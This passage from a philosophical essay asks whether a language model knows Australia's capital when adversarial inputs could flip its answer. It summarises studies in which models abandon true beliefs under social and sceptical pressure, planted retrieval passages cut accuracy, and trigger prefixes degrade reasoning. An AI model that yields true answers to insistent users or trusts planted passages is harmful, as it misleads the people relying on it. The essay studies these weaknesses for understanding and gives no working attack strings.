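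The lower figures are more useful here, because a model that concedes that nothing is certain but still answers "Canberra" has not changed its answer. Partial cases were also judged unreliably. The model that scored the replies agreed with a human 77.6 per cent of the time on whether a reply had conceded anything, and two humans agreed with each other on only 70 per cent of a smaller sample. Only 20 of the 90 prompts concerned factual matters, so even the lower figures provide little evidence about questions such as the names of capital cities.

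Au and Noronha continued the conversation with four of the models, adding an argument from another philosopher. Llama 3.3 70B moved back towards its original position in 47.0 per cent of cases, while Nemotron, which had resisted best at first, moved further from its original position in 31.6 per cent. A model's flip rate on a single prompt therefore poorly predicts how it will respond to longer questioning.

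*Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026), the study closest to the Canberra example, uses long questioning throughout. Sokol and colleagues tried to talk models out of five propositions: the Earth is round, the Moon landings happened, evolution is true, 2 + 2 = 4, and Madrid is the capital of Spain. They tested eight models available in October 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and eight successors in February 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each conversation began with a false statement, such as "Barcelona is the capital of Spain", which the model rejected.

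The researchers then argued that the model had no real knowledge, only patterns from its training data. They appealed to friendship and trust, and used its earlier concessions against it. When its defence was good, they criticised its style of argument. Their only evidence about Spain was their own word that the model was wrong. Much of this is closer to pressure than to testimony, and the comparison with false testimony fits it less well, because a person who says "Barcelona" to satisfy an insistent friend usually hasn't changed her mind.

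Appeals to the relationship were enough to make all eight earlier models give way, typically within three to eight turns. Some later models resisted those appeals, so the researchers moved on to sceptical arguments and attacks on the model's way of arguing. Every later model eventually gave way too. Sokol and colleagues conclude that none of the models protected these propositions as people are thought to protect their most basic beliefs, though they did not test any people with the same script.

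These conversations show that some sequences of messages can change a model's answer, but not how often they succeed. The researchers ran each conversation five times and counted the model as having given way if it did so in any run. They say explicitly that this does not estimate a rate. The paper also gives two accounts of the procedure. According to the methods section, they stopped a run once the model gave way, but according to a figure caption, every conversation went on for 20 turns. If the caption is right, a model had up to a hundred opportunities to slip, and a single slip counted as giving way. The result is strong evidence against the claim that a model would hold on to "Madrid" whatever a user wrote, but it doesn't show how easily an ordinary conversation would go wrong.

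Not every model that gave way formed a false belief, either. Sokol and colleagues counted a model as giving way if it endorsed the false statement or openly suspended judgement about the true one, and their summary doesn't separate the two. A model that refuses to say whether Madrid is the capital of Spain has lost a true belief without acquiring a false one, and that loss doesn't make its original belief unsafe. Gemini and DeepSeek models did accept that Barcelona is the capital, but they may have been playing along. The researchers told models not to treat the claim as hypothetical and excluded replies that openly did so, but they acknowledge that they couldn't rule out unannounced pretence.

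### Planted passages

When a chatbot consults the web, a search system first selects passages that seem to match the question. The model then writes its answer with the question and those passages in its context. A planted passage therefore changes the answer only if the search system selects it and the model relies on it over its training and any true passages beside it.

Planted passages are the nearest match to Henry's façades. Both imitate the real thing and are in place before anyone looks or asks. A misleading prompt requires someone to intervene in the conversation, but a forged page can sit on the web until an innocent user asks about Australia. Unlike Henry, who sees either a façade or a barn, a model often fetches several passages at once and may get the forgery along with a true page that contradicts it. A closer human case would be a woman who looks up Australia's capital in a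 library where vandals have replaced some of the atlases. If she happens to take down a genuine one, she is in Henry's position. If she answers from memory, the forged atlases seem irrelevant, as do planted passages when a model answers without searching.

Experiments by Lee and colleagues give some idea of how a bad passage in the context affects a model's answers. Besides random documents, the researchers gave models passages that another language model had written to resemble each question without helping to answer it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two sets of questions that require combining facts from several documents.

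| Model and question set | Nothing added | Random document | Passage resembling the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MultihopRAG | 84.0 | 81.0 | 33.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Musique | 87.3 | 85.0 | 37.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MultihopRAG | 77.0 | 74.0 | 72.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Musique | 85.0 | 74.0 | 64.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 (May 2025), MultihopRAG | 70.0 | 41.0 | 63.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 (May 2025), Musique | 80.0 | 69.0 | 67.2 |

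How far a bad passage misleads a model varies with the model and the questions. Gemini lost more than half of its correct answers when given look-alike passages and hardly any when given random documents, as one would expect if it treated the look-alikes as relevant sources. But gpt-oss-120b lost only a few points on MultihopRAG, where random documents hurt DeepSeek R1 far more than look-alikes did. On a third set of questions about searched material, Gemini's score fell only from 65.6 to 64.0.

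Lee and colleagues also let models use tools such as search and a calculator. Tool use improved their results when the context was clean and made them worse when it was not. According to the researchers, such set-ups encourage a model to rely on whatever its tools return, and an error from one step then feeds into the next.

Lee and colleagues' experiment is indirect evidence about planted passages. An attacker's passage would state a particular falsehood, which might work better than a passage that merely fails to help. But the researchers put their passages straight into the context, whereas the search system would first have to retrieve an attacker's page. The capital of Australia is also a much easier question than the ones they tested, and most pages that discuss it get it right. A planted passage might flip that answer far less often than the Gemini figures suggest.

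### Evidence the model has not read

Some philosophers think that misleading evidence can defeat knowledge before anyone reads it. The classic cases come from Gilbert Harman's book *Thought* (1973). In one, Donald has told you that he will spend the summer in Italy, and you saw him off at the airport. He is in Italy, but he wants you to think he is in California, so he writes letters describing his stay in San Francisco and has someone there mail them to you. You have been away, and two of the letters are unopened in your pile of mail. When someone asks where Donald is, you say "Italy". Harman thinks you don't know this, even though you are right and have good reasons.

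In another of Harman's cases, an assassin kills a political leader, and the leader's associates announce on television that the attempt failed. A reporter who saw the killing had already telephoned the true story to his newspaper. Jill reads the story and believes it. She hasn't heard the denial, but everyone around her has, and they no longer know what to think. Harman finds it implausible that she knows about the death merely because she lacks evidence everyone else has.

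Harman's explanation of these verdicts is that when you conclude that Donald is in Italy, you also assume there is no further evidence that would undermine your conclusion. The letters make that assumption false, so your belief rests on a falsehood, as Smith's does in Gettier's example. Harman did not think all unread evidence has this effect, and he gave no exact rule for when it does. If Donald had written the letters but left them in a drawer in Italy, it would be much more natural to say you still know where he is.

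Donald's letters are a good model of a planted passage because they bear on the question you are answering and would have changed a correct answer into a particular wrong one. Suppose that a forged page about Australia's move to Sydney is the top search result, and a model with web access answers "Canberra" just before opening it. If you don't know that Donald is in Italy, it is hard to see why the model should know the capital. A forged page that no search system would return is more like the letters in the drawer.

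Harman says that the televised denial defeats Jill's knowledge, even though she isn't about to turn on a television and the denial may pose little danger to her belief. By the same reasoning, a model with no web access could lose its knowledge of the capital because a hoax had spread since its training, even if nobody was going to mention the hoax to it. That is difficult to accept, and it may count against Harman's verdict on Jill. Even the verdict about the letters has an odd result, since you could regain your knowledge of Donald's whereabouts by throwing the letters away unread. But knocking down the façades would likewise restore Henry's knowledge, so anyone who accepts the usual verdict about the barns already has to accept a similar result.

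Harman's cases apply only to evidence that exists. The mistaken belief that Sydney is Australia's capital is common, and a model trained on web text has very probably met it many times. The model has already taken in that evidence and still answers "Canberra". A string of gibberish is not evidence about Australia, even if someone has written it down. A lie that no one has told, or a page that no one has forged, is not unread evidence in Harman's sense. A critic who thinks that merely possible text defeats the model's knowledge needs a different kind of argument.

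## Test the argument that existence alone defeats knowledge

The simplest such argument appeals to how little would have had to change. The user typed one short question, and a few more words would have turned the model's correct answer into a wrong one. The argument needs method-based safety, since proposition-based safety ignores flipped answers altogether. It goes like this:

1. Some text exists that would make the model answer "Sydney" if someone added it to the question.
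2. The question with this text added differs little from the question alone.
3. If two inputs differ little, a world where the model receives one is close to a world where it receives the other.
4. So there is a close world where the model answers the same question by the same method and gets it wrong.
5. So the model could easily have been wrong, and it doesn't know that Canberra is the capital.

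If knowledge requires safety and the premises are true, we should accept the conclusion. It is hard to deny that flipping text exists, since many kinds of text change models' answers. But "exists" can mean several things here, and the premise linking small differences to close worlds is false.

### What it means for flipping text to exist

A flipping text can exist in three senses. It is *possible* if some sequence of characters would have this effect, whether or not anyone ever types it. It is *written* if someone has already written it down, perhaps in the appendix to a research paper. It is *within reach* of this conversation if it could easily have ended up in the model's context.

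If possible text is enough, the premise is almost certainly true, but the comparison with the barns fails. Papier-mâché façades are possible in every district. If their possibility counted against Henry, he wouldn't know that he was seeing a barn in the ordinary district either, and Goldman's two versions of the story would get the same verdict. If a critic accepts this and says that Henry never knows, then language models are no worse off than people, and adversarial inputs don't explain why the models lack knowledge.

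Text that someone has written is more like Goldman's façades in Sweden. It is a little more threatening than merely possible text, because someone who wanted to use it could copy it rather than discover it. Still, a string in an appendix that nobody in the conversation has read doesn't seem to put the model's answer at risk.

Adversarial text that could easily have been in the prompt does put the model's knowledge at risk, even without an attacker. Suppose a developer testing a chatbot adds a known flipping string to a random half of all conversations, and this conversation happens to get the plain question. The model could then very easily have answered "Sydney", and its position is much like Henry's.

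The argument therefore needs another premise, because it starts only from the possibility of text that flips the model's answer, while its conclusion requires that the model could easily have received such text. A critic might appeal to the number of these texts, or to how little they change the input.

### Many flipping texts can still be hard to hit

A huge number of strings can flip a model's answer even if a random string is very unlikely to do so, as some invented figures show. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the words and fragments of words that it reads. There are then 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens that someone could add to the question. If one in 10¹² of them makes the model answer "Sydney", then 10⁸⁸ strings flip the answer, which is more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Yet if people picked a billion of the 10¹⁰⁰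 strings at random and added one to each conversation, the chance of even one flip would be about 0.1 per cent.

If the flipping strings in this example are scattered at random, most strings are also within two tokens of one that flips the answer. Changing two tokens of any 20-token string can produce about 1.9 × 10¹² different strings, and about two of them would flip the answer. Someone changing tokens at random would still almost never find one.

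Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), who first described adversarial examples, suspected something similar. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, they used a search procedure to find barely visible changes that made image classifiers mislabel pictures, and they succeeded with every image they tried. They suggested that the altered images are extremely improbable yet dense, "much like the rational numbers", so that one lies near virtually every ordinary image. They also admitted that they didn't know how often such images occur.

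Their measurements fit the suggestion. Three small networks misread about 2 per cent of ordinary handwritten digits. Adversarial changes raised the error rate to 100 per cent, while random noise of about the same size raised it only to between 2.2 and 2.6 per cent. Images altered to fool one network also fooled other networks, including one trained on different digits, more often than noise did. If the same is true of text, a string written to attack one model may also fool another.

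*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) describes a classifier that sorts real numbers into positive and negative and is wrong only about the rational ones. A randomly drawn real number is practically certain to be irrational, so the classifier passes every random test, even though every number has errors arbitrarily close to it. If a small difference in the number were enough to make a possible world close, none of the classifier's answers would be safe.

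This is an artificial classifier, and real networks probably don't look like it. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) found that errors fill broad regions, and rejected the picture Szegedy had helped propose a year earlier. If you change an image far enough in the right direction, the network keeps giving a wrong answer. This makes errors easier to find on purpose, but not necessarily by accident. Random noise rarely changes an image in the right direction, because its effects on the answer mostly cancel out.

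Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, measured both the error rate and the distance to the nearest error in one system. They trained a network to tell which of two 500-dimensional spheres a point lies on. The spheres shared a centre and had radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on 50 million points, the network made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. A deliberate search still found mistakes, and the average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest mistake was 0.18. In a random sample of 10,000 points from that sphere, the two closest were 1.25 apart. A typical point was therefore far closer to an error than to any other point in such a sample.

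Gilmer and colleagues also proved that, in this setting, the average distance to the nearest error can't exceed a limit that depends only on the error rate and the number of dimensions. The limit is about 0.10 for a model that errs on one point in a hundred and about 0.21 for one that errs on one in a million, so cutting the error rate ten-thousandfold only about doubles the limit. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) makes a similar claim about errors that require changing only a few of an input's coordinates, which is more like changing a few tokens. It calls them a natural by-product of dividing a high-dimensional space into a limited number of labelled regions. Prompts aren't points on a sphere, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. But if anything like it holds for text, we learn little more from finding an error near the question than that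 the model is fallible.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, fed three very small models random inputs, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or jumbled English words. They chose next words that the models predicted for between one input in 100,000 and one in a billion. Measuring such low rates took about 4.3 billion random inputs for each model and type of input. With a budget of 65,536 runs, random sampling would almost never have produced any of the chosen words, but methods that steered towards promising inputs gave useful estimates. Wu and Hilton warn that rare inputs can become much more likely when an adversary chooses them. The 0.1 per cent in the invented example is therefore the chance of finding a flipping string at random, and someone searching for one may need far fewer attempts.

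Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, point out that behaviour too rare for testers to see can become noticeable once enough people use a model. They study unusual responses to fixed prompts, but the point applies to unusual prompts too. If ten billion conversations a day included a random 20-token string, an accidental flip would occur about every hundred days at the invented rate.

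The existence of adversarial prompts that flip an answer doesn't by itself make every other user's answer unsafe. On Pritchard's view of lotteries, the low probability of a flip cannot show that it was a remote possibility. But the user who asked about Australia added no random text, so she is like someone who never bought a ticket. She couldn't easily have won just because some tickets win. A user who pastes pages of machine-generated characters into the chat has, in effect, bought a ticket. Pritchard's reasoning would count against the answer that user gets, though it could still be safe on Vandenburgh's threshold view.

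### A small difference does not make a close world

To complete the argument, the critic could instead assume that worlds are close when the model's inputs differ only slightly. Vandenburgh gives two examples that count against this, both about a hospital's model that correctly detects Covid in a patient's chest x-ray. In the first, the patient is positioned a few centimetres differently. That could easily have happened, but the new image may be very different pixel by pixel, because its parts no longer line up with those of the old one. In the second, the patient doesn't have Covid, but someone has hacked the hospital's records and made his x-ray identical to the original image. A great deal would have had to change for this to happen, even though the model's input is the same.

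The hacked record is a counterexample to the premise, because the inputs are identical and the world is still remote. The shifted patient shows that a world can be close even when the inputs differ greatly. The same is true of prompts. The user could easily have asked about the capital at the end of a long message about her holiday, which would have changed the input by thousands of characters. A particular string of 20 meaningless tokens would have changed it far less, but she was never likely to type it.

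Some small changes do belong to close worlds. She could easily have typed "captial". If that slip would have made the model answer "Sydney", then its answer was unsafe, and the critic is right about that model. But that world is close because people often mistype words, not because the two spellings are similar. Likewise, if ordinary irrelevant material often accompanies a question, a world where it flips the answer may well be close. The random documents that kept some models from answering correctly in the experiments by Lee and colleagues are an example of such material.

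A critic could reply that a world's closeness depends on how little has to change to reach it. In Pritchard's lottery, only a few coloured balls need to fall differently. Typing the flipping text requires only a few different finger movements, so by the critic's standard that world should be just as close.

Pritchard's own contrast with the newspaper suggests that a change can be tiny on the page and still not be one that could easily have happened. A single wrong digit would make the printed result false, but respected newspapers go to great lengths to get it right. The Canberra example is somewhat different, because nobody takes comparable care to keep gibberish out of the prompt. But people asking questions don't choose characters at random, as a lottery machine chooses balls. This exact gibberish would appear only if someone had a reason to find it and add it, or by an extraordinary accident.

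### Reliable but fragile

Pritchard's work on generative AI gives the critic stronger support, because he denies that a good record makes a source safe. Besides the parachute that nearly fails on every jump, he describes a car that barely starts each time the driver turns the key. It may start nearly every morning, but it can't be trusted. He also observes that skydivers carry a second parachute so that a single failure won't be enough to kill them, not because the main one often fails. If he is right, we can't defend the model just by pointing out that it almost always gets Australia's capital right.

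But the flawed parachute comes close to failing even when nobody interferes with it. Any parachute will fail if someone cuts its lines, but that doesn't make every parachute fragile. To show that the model is like the flawed parachute, a critic would need evidence that the model nearly answers "Sydney" to the plain question.

We can check this for a particular model. If it gives "Canberra" a probability of 51 per cent and "Sydney" 48, it only just gets the answer right, and an extra space in the prompt might change its answer. If it gives "Canberra" 99.9 per cent, and still does when users reword the question or add a greeting, it isn't close to failing, even though some elaborate string would change its answer.

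Pritchard's evidence is mainly about hallucinations. He notes that a chatbot usually withdraws a fabrication as soon as a user points it out, and he takes this as a sign of what the writer Johan Fredrikzon calls "epistemic indifference". On this account, training has made true answers the default, but the system doesn't care whether they are true. Sokol and colleagues' conversations partly fit this account, since models that withdraw falsehoods under pressure can be made to withdraw truths as well. But neither the invented references nor a general indifference to truth shows how close the model came to an error about Australia.

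His most vivid case is the pairs of look-alike images, for which he cites Su and colleagues' 2019 method for finding single-pixel changes that create such pairs. Errors that researchers have to search for are weak evidence that a system easily goes wrong when nobody is searching. Hallucinations are better evidence of fragility, because they happen without any attacker.

Pritchard, however, thinks the pixel cases make it obvious that the system isn't seeing what is in the images at all, even when it describes them correctly. He uses the cases mainly to make this point rather than to show that errors are close, and it suggests another argument that doesn't depend on close worlds.

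### What a flip might reveal about the correct answer

Suppose a pupil correctly says that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Her teacher repeats the question with an irrelevant remark about cats, and she says "Sydney". The teacher might then doubt that she knew the answer the first time. The strange question is useful even though nobody would normally mention cats in a geography test, because it may reveal what her earlier answer was based on.

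Goodfellow and colleagues drew this kind of conclusion about image classifiers. They took Szegedy and colleagues' results to suggest that even classifiers with excellent test scores hadn't learned the concepts behind the labels. They compared such a classifier to "a Potemkin village", after the fake settlements Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great, because it works on naturally occurring data but is exposed as fake by inputs that are improbable in that data. In one experiment, they gave 10,000 images of random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits. It assigned some digit a probability above one half in 98.35 per cent of them, with an average confidence of 92.8 per cent.

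They also proposed a mechanism by which the same weights produce a model's right answers and its wrong ones. Suppose a classifier gives each pixel a weight and adds up the weighted evidence. An attacker who uses those weights can change every pixel slightly so that hundreds of tiny changes all push the total towards the wrong answer. When Goodfellow and colleagues did this to a simple model that distinguished 3s from 7s, its error rate rose from 1.6 to 99 per cent. How much this mechanism explains is disputed. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes that linear classifiers, which add up evidence in this way, don't always suffer from adversarial examples.

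Henry's eyesight is fine and the façades he sees are in the fields, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues' comparison to a Potemkin village treats the classifier's own competence as the façade. If that were true of the language model, it wouldn't know the capital even in an office where nobody would ever add hostile text. Its answer would be more like the reading of the stopped clock, and the assumption that the model works properly would be wrong. Showing this would take more evidence than the fact that hostile text can flip the model's answer.

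Vandenburgh describes a better test for wrong features. Some image classifiers identify gulls partly by the water behind them. To find out whether a correct answer depended on the water, you replace the gull with a warbler and keep the water. If the classifier still labels the image "gull", it was relying on the background. An answer flip instead keeps the question and changes the surroundings. This shows that the question alone doesn't guarantee the answer "Canberra", but it doesn't show that anything other than the question produced the original answer. Similarly, a sedative can make the geography teacher say "Sydney" without showing that she had the wrong reasons for saying "Canberra" when sober.

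Even when an irrelevant feature influences a model's calculation, the answer may be safe. Vandenburgh invents a model that has to report whether x is 0 or 1. It calculates x + 0.3xy, where y is also 0 or 1, and reports that x is 1 if the result is above 0.5. The value of y is irrelevant to the question and sometimes changes the result, but the model's answer is always right.

Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler network on the two spheres, and we can see exactly what was wrong inside it because its rule comes down to 500 numbers. The rule is perfect only if every number lies within a known range. After training on a million points, 325 of the 500 lay outside it. The network had adversarial examples, and it would have been correct to infer from them that it had learned the wrong rule. But its estimated error rate was about one in 10²⁰, because on a typical point the numbers that were too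 high and too low balanced out. (The caption to a chart in the paper gives 394 wrong numbers and a rate of one in 10¹¹.) When the researchers trained the network on 50 million points, it learned a perfect rule.

So a flip can reveal a real flaw, but it is harder to say that the flaw made the network's correct answers lucky. The stopped clock is right at 8:14 by coincidence, whereas this network's numbers balance out for almost every point, for a mathematical reason. Someone who thinks knowledge requires the right rule may still deny that the network knows anything, but there is little to object to if knowledge only requires that the network could not easily have been wrong.

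In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner questions whether the features that attackers exploit are wrong at all. Buckner sets the Potemkin remark against 2019 experiments by Ilyas and colleagues. They trained a network entirely on adversarial images, with labels that looked wrong to people, and it still classified new, ordinary images well. It must have learned something from the altered images that goes with the categories. In another experiment, they removed the features that attacks exploit from the training images. Networks trained on these images were harder to fool, but less accurate on ordinary images. Buckner concludes that the features help to predict the correct label and aren't just accidents of a particular training set, even though people can't recognise them.

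Buckner connects this with a puzzle about which patterns we are entitled to expect to continue. The philosopher W. V. Quine thought that some patterns seem natural to us because noticing them helped our ancestors survive. If so, a pattern that only a machine can detect might still be real. But Buckner allows that some of these patterns may be artefacts of the processing, like lens flares in a photograph. An artefact can be useful for prediction and still mislead anyone who doesn't know its source, and Buckner thinks researchers need a theory to tell artefacts from real features.

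People also rely on features they can't describe. A woman may recognise her son's voice on the phone without being able to say how, and a skilled impressionist could use the same features to fool her. It doesn't follow that she never knows it is her son. If a model's answer depends on similar cues, an adversarial prompt that flips the answer shows that someone can forge those cues, but they could still be good cues when nobody has forged them.

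Buckner's reply helps less with the Canberra example than with images. The pixels of a photograph are evidence about what it shows, but the words "What is the capital of Australia?" only specify what the user wants to know. The evidence that the capital is Canberra was in the texts the model learned from, so a hidden but genuine feature of the question could add little support for the answer. A hidden bad feature is also unlikely, because the question is only six words long and a tester can vary each of them.

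To do the equivalent of replacing the gull with a warbler, the tester could keep most of the question's wording but ask for something else, such as the largest city in Australia (Sydney) or the seat of Australia's government in 1910 (Melbourne). If the model answers "Canberra" to both, it is probably just associating the name with the country, and its correct answer about the capital is partly luck. If it gets both of these and the original question right, the flip looks more like interference with a sound method.

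## Test the argument that adversarial inputs are remote possibilities

If the model's method is sound, its answer "Canberra" is lucky only if text that flips the answer could easily have reached the model. Vandenburgh argues that normally it could not. He points out that a determined deceiver could also fool people with convincing lies, barn façades, or mules disguised as zebras. We still learn things by listening and looking, because normally nobody is trying to deceive us. Vandenburgh applies the same standard to machine-learning systems, asking whether an attack is likely enough where people use them, not whether one could succeed.

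Applied to the Canberra example, the argument goes like this:

1. A capable adversary could make a person misjudge almost anything she sees or hears.
2. People nevertheless know many things by sight and from what others tell them.
3. So the mere possibility of a successful attack doesn't defeat knowledge.
4. An attack that doesn't happen defeats knowledge only if it was likely enough in the place where someone formed the belief.
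5. In most places where people ask a model for the capital of Australia, an attack on the answer is unlikely.
6. So in most places adversarial inputs don't defeat the model's knowledge of the capital.

The philosopher Fred Dretske introduced the mule example in 1970. A father at the zoo looks into a pen and tells his son that the animals are zebras. He is right, but he would have said the same if they were mules disguised by the zoo. Most people think he knows they are zebras, and Dretske agreed, even though nothing the father can see rules out disguised mules. The disguised mules would be as convincing as the façades in Henry's district, but only the façades are really there. If that explains why we judge the two cases differently, the model can know the capital without anyone ruling out an attack, as long as there is no serious chance of one.

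On this argument, an operator can also protect a model's knowledge without changing the model, by keeping attackers away from it. Vandenburgh accepts that this won't work everywhere. Nobody can secure the photographs and posts on social media, so a system that recognises faces or detects bots there may have to withstand attacks itself. People face the same danger. He thinks that if enough of a site's news stories are fabricated, a reader can no longer know that a genuine story is genuine without further evidence.

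### Are people as easy to fool?

A critic can accept all this about people and deny that it applies to models. Disguising a mule as a zebra takes work, whereas a trigger string may take little work to make and doesn't resemble anything in particular. If people had no similar weakness, it would be less clear that we should treat people and models alike.

People have a similar weakness, at least in vision. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) reported that images altered to fool networks also led people who saw them briefly to make more mistakes. In one experiment in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), 38 people glimpsed altered photographs and chose between two categories, such as cat and dog. As a control, some photographs had the alterations added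 upside down, which largely removes their effect on networks. People's error rate was between 4 and 9 percentage points higher with the upright alterations than with the upside-down ones. The effect size (Cohen's d, the difference in averages divided by the spread of the results) was 0.66, which is moderate.

Subtler alterations had much less effect on people. Hundreds of people compared two versions of the same picture for as long as they liked and said, for instance, which of two omelettes looked more like a cat. When no pixel had changed by more than 2 levels on a scale of 0 to 255, they picked the version the researchers had altered towards that category 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A neural network that had not been used to make the pictures picked it 85.3 per cent of the time. The effect size for people was about 0.2. People asked to say what a picture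 showed made few mistakes even with larger alterations, so the small bias in the comparisons does not mean that people mistook the omelette for a cat.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, produced far larger effects. They altered photographs using networks trained to resist adversarial changes. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among nine kinds of animal. At the largest size of alteration in the main tests, about 90 per cent of their answers no longer matched the original photograph. When the researchers designed the alterations to make people see a particular animal, people chose that animal 60 per cent of the time, against about 11 per cent by chance. These alterations were less than a quarter the size of the typical difference between two photographs, and random changes of the same size leave human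 judgement intact. Alterations made with ordinary networks had almost no effect on people.

*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* is more sceptical. It found that people agreed only weakly with networks about adversarial images, and that agreement fell to near chance once the researchers controlled for factors such as the choice of images and the answer options. Some of the agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on colour and other superficial features. Gaziv and colleagues' results suggest that how people respond depends heavily on which network produces the images.

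What counts as a mistake is also unclear. Gaziv and colleagues counted an answer as an error if it didn't match the original photograph. But if someone alters a picture of a dog until most people see a cat, "cat" may be a fair description of the altered picture. By contrast, adding gibberish to a question about Australia's capital doesn't change the correct answer, so "Sydney" is still a mistake.

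People and models differ less when the prompts are misleading. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a quiz while a partner in an online chat argued for one of the two options on each question. People chose the wrong option 35.36 per cent of the time when a paid human partner argued for it, and 45.67 per cent of the time when the partner was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024. Some people would have chosen the wrong option unaided, so these are not flip rates, and the questions included illusions and forecasts as well as trivia. But Claude's arguments for wrong answers made people less accurate than those who took the quiz alone.

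Human counterparts to trigger strings are much harder to find. Three meaningless words before a question might puzzle a geography teacher, but they wouldn't make her name a different capital. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) tested models that reason in internal states instead of written words. The researchers found three-token prefixes that greatly reduced the models' accuracy on maths problems. When they used another language model to check whether the prefixes could have changed the correct answers, it flagged two out of 145 in one test and none out of 128 in another. The researchers found the prefixes using direct access to the models' inner workings, which an outsider attacking a commercial chatbot usually lacks.

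The effort of making adversarial inputs separates people from models less clearly than one might expect. Gaziv and colleagues' program could alter 100 pictures to change what people saw in them in five minutes on a single graphics processor, after about eight days of training a network on four processors. The bigger difference is how often an attacker can reuse a success. Copies of a model share the same weights, so a string that works in one conversation will probably work in similar ones. People vary more. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) used networks to create pictures that different people would see differently. People also become suspicious. Liu and colleagues found that Claude grew less persuasive over repeated questions, whereas a model that keeps no memory between conversations has no record of earlier attempts when it processes the same string again.

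The parity therefore holds well for lies, partly for pictures and poorly for trigger strings. This only slightly weakens Vandenburgh's argument, because lies alone show that we can know things even when someone could have fooled us. A weakness that is easy to exploit is harmless where nobody exploits it, but more people are likely to try an attack if it takes little effort and can be reused. The claim that attacks on models are unlikely therefore needs its own evidence, and we can't infer it from the rarity of disguised mules.

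### Strange errors

Some critics object to the kind of mistake that machines make, not only to its consequences. Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Trustworthy AI*, discuss Roger, a character invented by the philosopher Paul Humphreys. Roger looks at photographs and says whether they show cubes. He is nearly always right, but when he gets a cube wrong, he may call it a hippopotamus. Humphreys thinks such a mistake should undermine our confidence that Roger's beliefs about cubes are justified, however often he is right.

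Rathkopf and Heinrichs call this a *strange error*, meaning an error that results from a change people wouldn't notice or would think irrelevant, and that people would find radically wrong if they knew the truth. Some ordinary photographs cause image classifiers to make strange errors, so no attacker is needed. Rathkopf and Heinrichs say that normal people in good conditions don't make them, so we can usually judge a person by how often she is right. They deny that we can judge a machine this way. If a medical system gets 990 of 1,000 cases right and an oncologist gets 950, it doesn't follow that we have more reason to believe the system when the two disagree.

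"Sydney" fits only half of this definition. If gibberish produces the answer, the cause is irrelevant to the question, but people often make the same mistake. "Hippopotamus" would be a much stranger answer but no more false, and safety concerns only whether a false answer could easily have occurred. Someone who thinks strangeness matters in itself must say that knowledge depends on what a believer's errors are like as well as on how easily they could have occurred.

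Vandenburgh answers in a footnote that strange errors are not unique to machines. Mistaking a papier-mâché façade for a barn would seem strange to anyone who thought about the world in terms of what things are made of. He thinks the probability of the errors is what matters. Roger's case partly supports this. Roger calls cubes hippopotamuses without anyone interfering, so his errors are close possibilities. If he did it only after someone had spent days finding the right way to doctor a photograph, we would have less reason to distrust him the rest of the time.

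Vandenburgh's reply does not address Rathkopf and Heinrichs's argument that strange errors are practically impossible to anticipate. They argue that machines group possible answers differently from us and that the inputs that cause the errors look harmless. If they are right, we may be unable to say how probable the errors are. This is mainly a problem for whoever has to assess the model, since an answer can be safe even if no one can show that it is. Humphreys suggested accepting only models for which no input produces an answer too far from the truth. But that rule covers even the most remote inputs, and Rathkopf and Heinrichs point out that we could not be certain a model satisfies it, however much we tested it.

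### Three measures of remoteness

Vandenburgh says that worlds with attackers are far from normal circumstances. "Far" could mean that a lot would have to change for an attack to happen, that an attack is improbable, or that it would be abnormal.

The simplest way to measure how remote a possibility is is by how much would have to change for it to happen. In an office where nobody has thought of attacking the model, a lot would have to change, because someone would have to want the flip, find a trigger string and insert it. Much less would have to change if an attacker already had a working string and was using it on other conversations. This measure fits many of our judgements, but it is unclear how to count changes, and in a lottery a very small change can lead to a very improbable result.

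Vandenburgh's own proposal uses probability. Suppose a hospital's model detects Covid but mistakes SARS for it. Where SARS is rare, its Covid diagnoses may be safe. In a hospital with many SARS patients, all of them are unsafe, even the correct ones, because a patient with Covid could easily have been a patient with SARS. To use invented figures, if the model diagnoses Covid in 100 patients with Covid and one with SARS, about 1 per cent of these diagnoses are wrong. If there are 50 patients with SARS, a third are wrong, although the model hasn't changed. Vandenburgh's threshold for close possibilities applies here to the probability that a patient diagnosed with Covid has SARS, but he doesn't say how high the threshold is.

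This proposal needs rewording before it applies to the Canberra example, because it considers only cases where the model gives the same output and so leaves out flips. To make them count, we have to hold the question fixed instead:

> The model's answer is unsafe if, when someone asks this question in this setting, the probability of a false answer is above the threshold.

The contribution of adversarial inputs to this probability is the chance that the context contains hostile text multiplied by the chance that such text flips this answer. If one conversation in 1,000 contains hostile text, and 2 per cent of that text would flip the answer, the contribution is one in 50,000. If half of conversations contain hostile text, and it flips the answer a fifth of the time, the contribution is one in ten. A threshold of one in 100 would make the first answer safe and the second unsafe.

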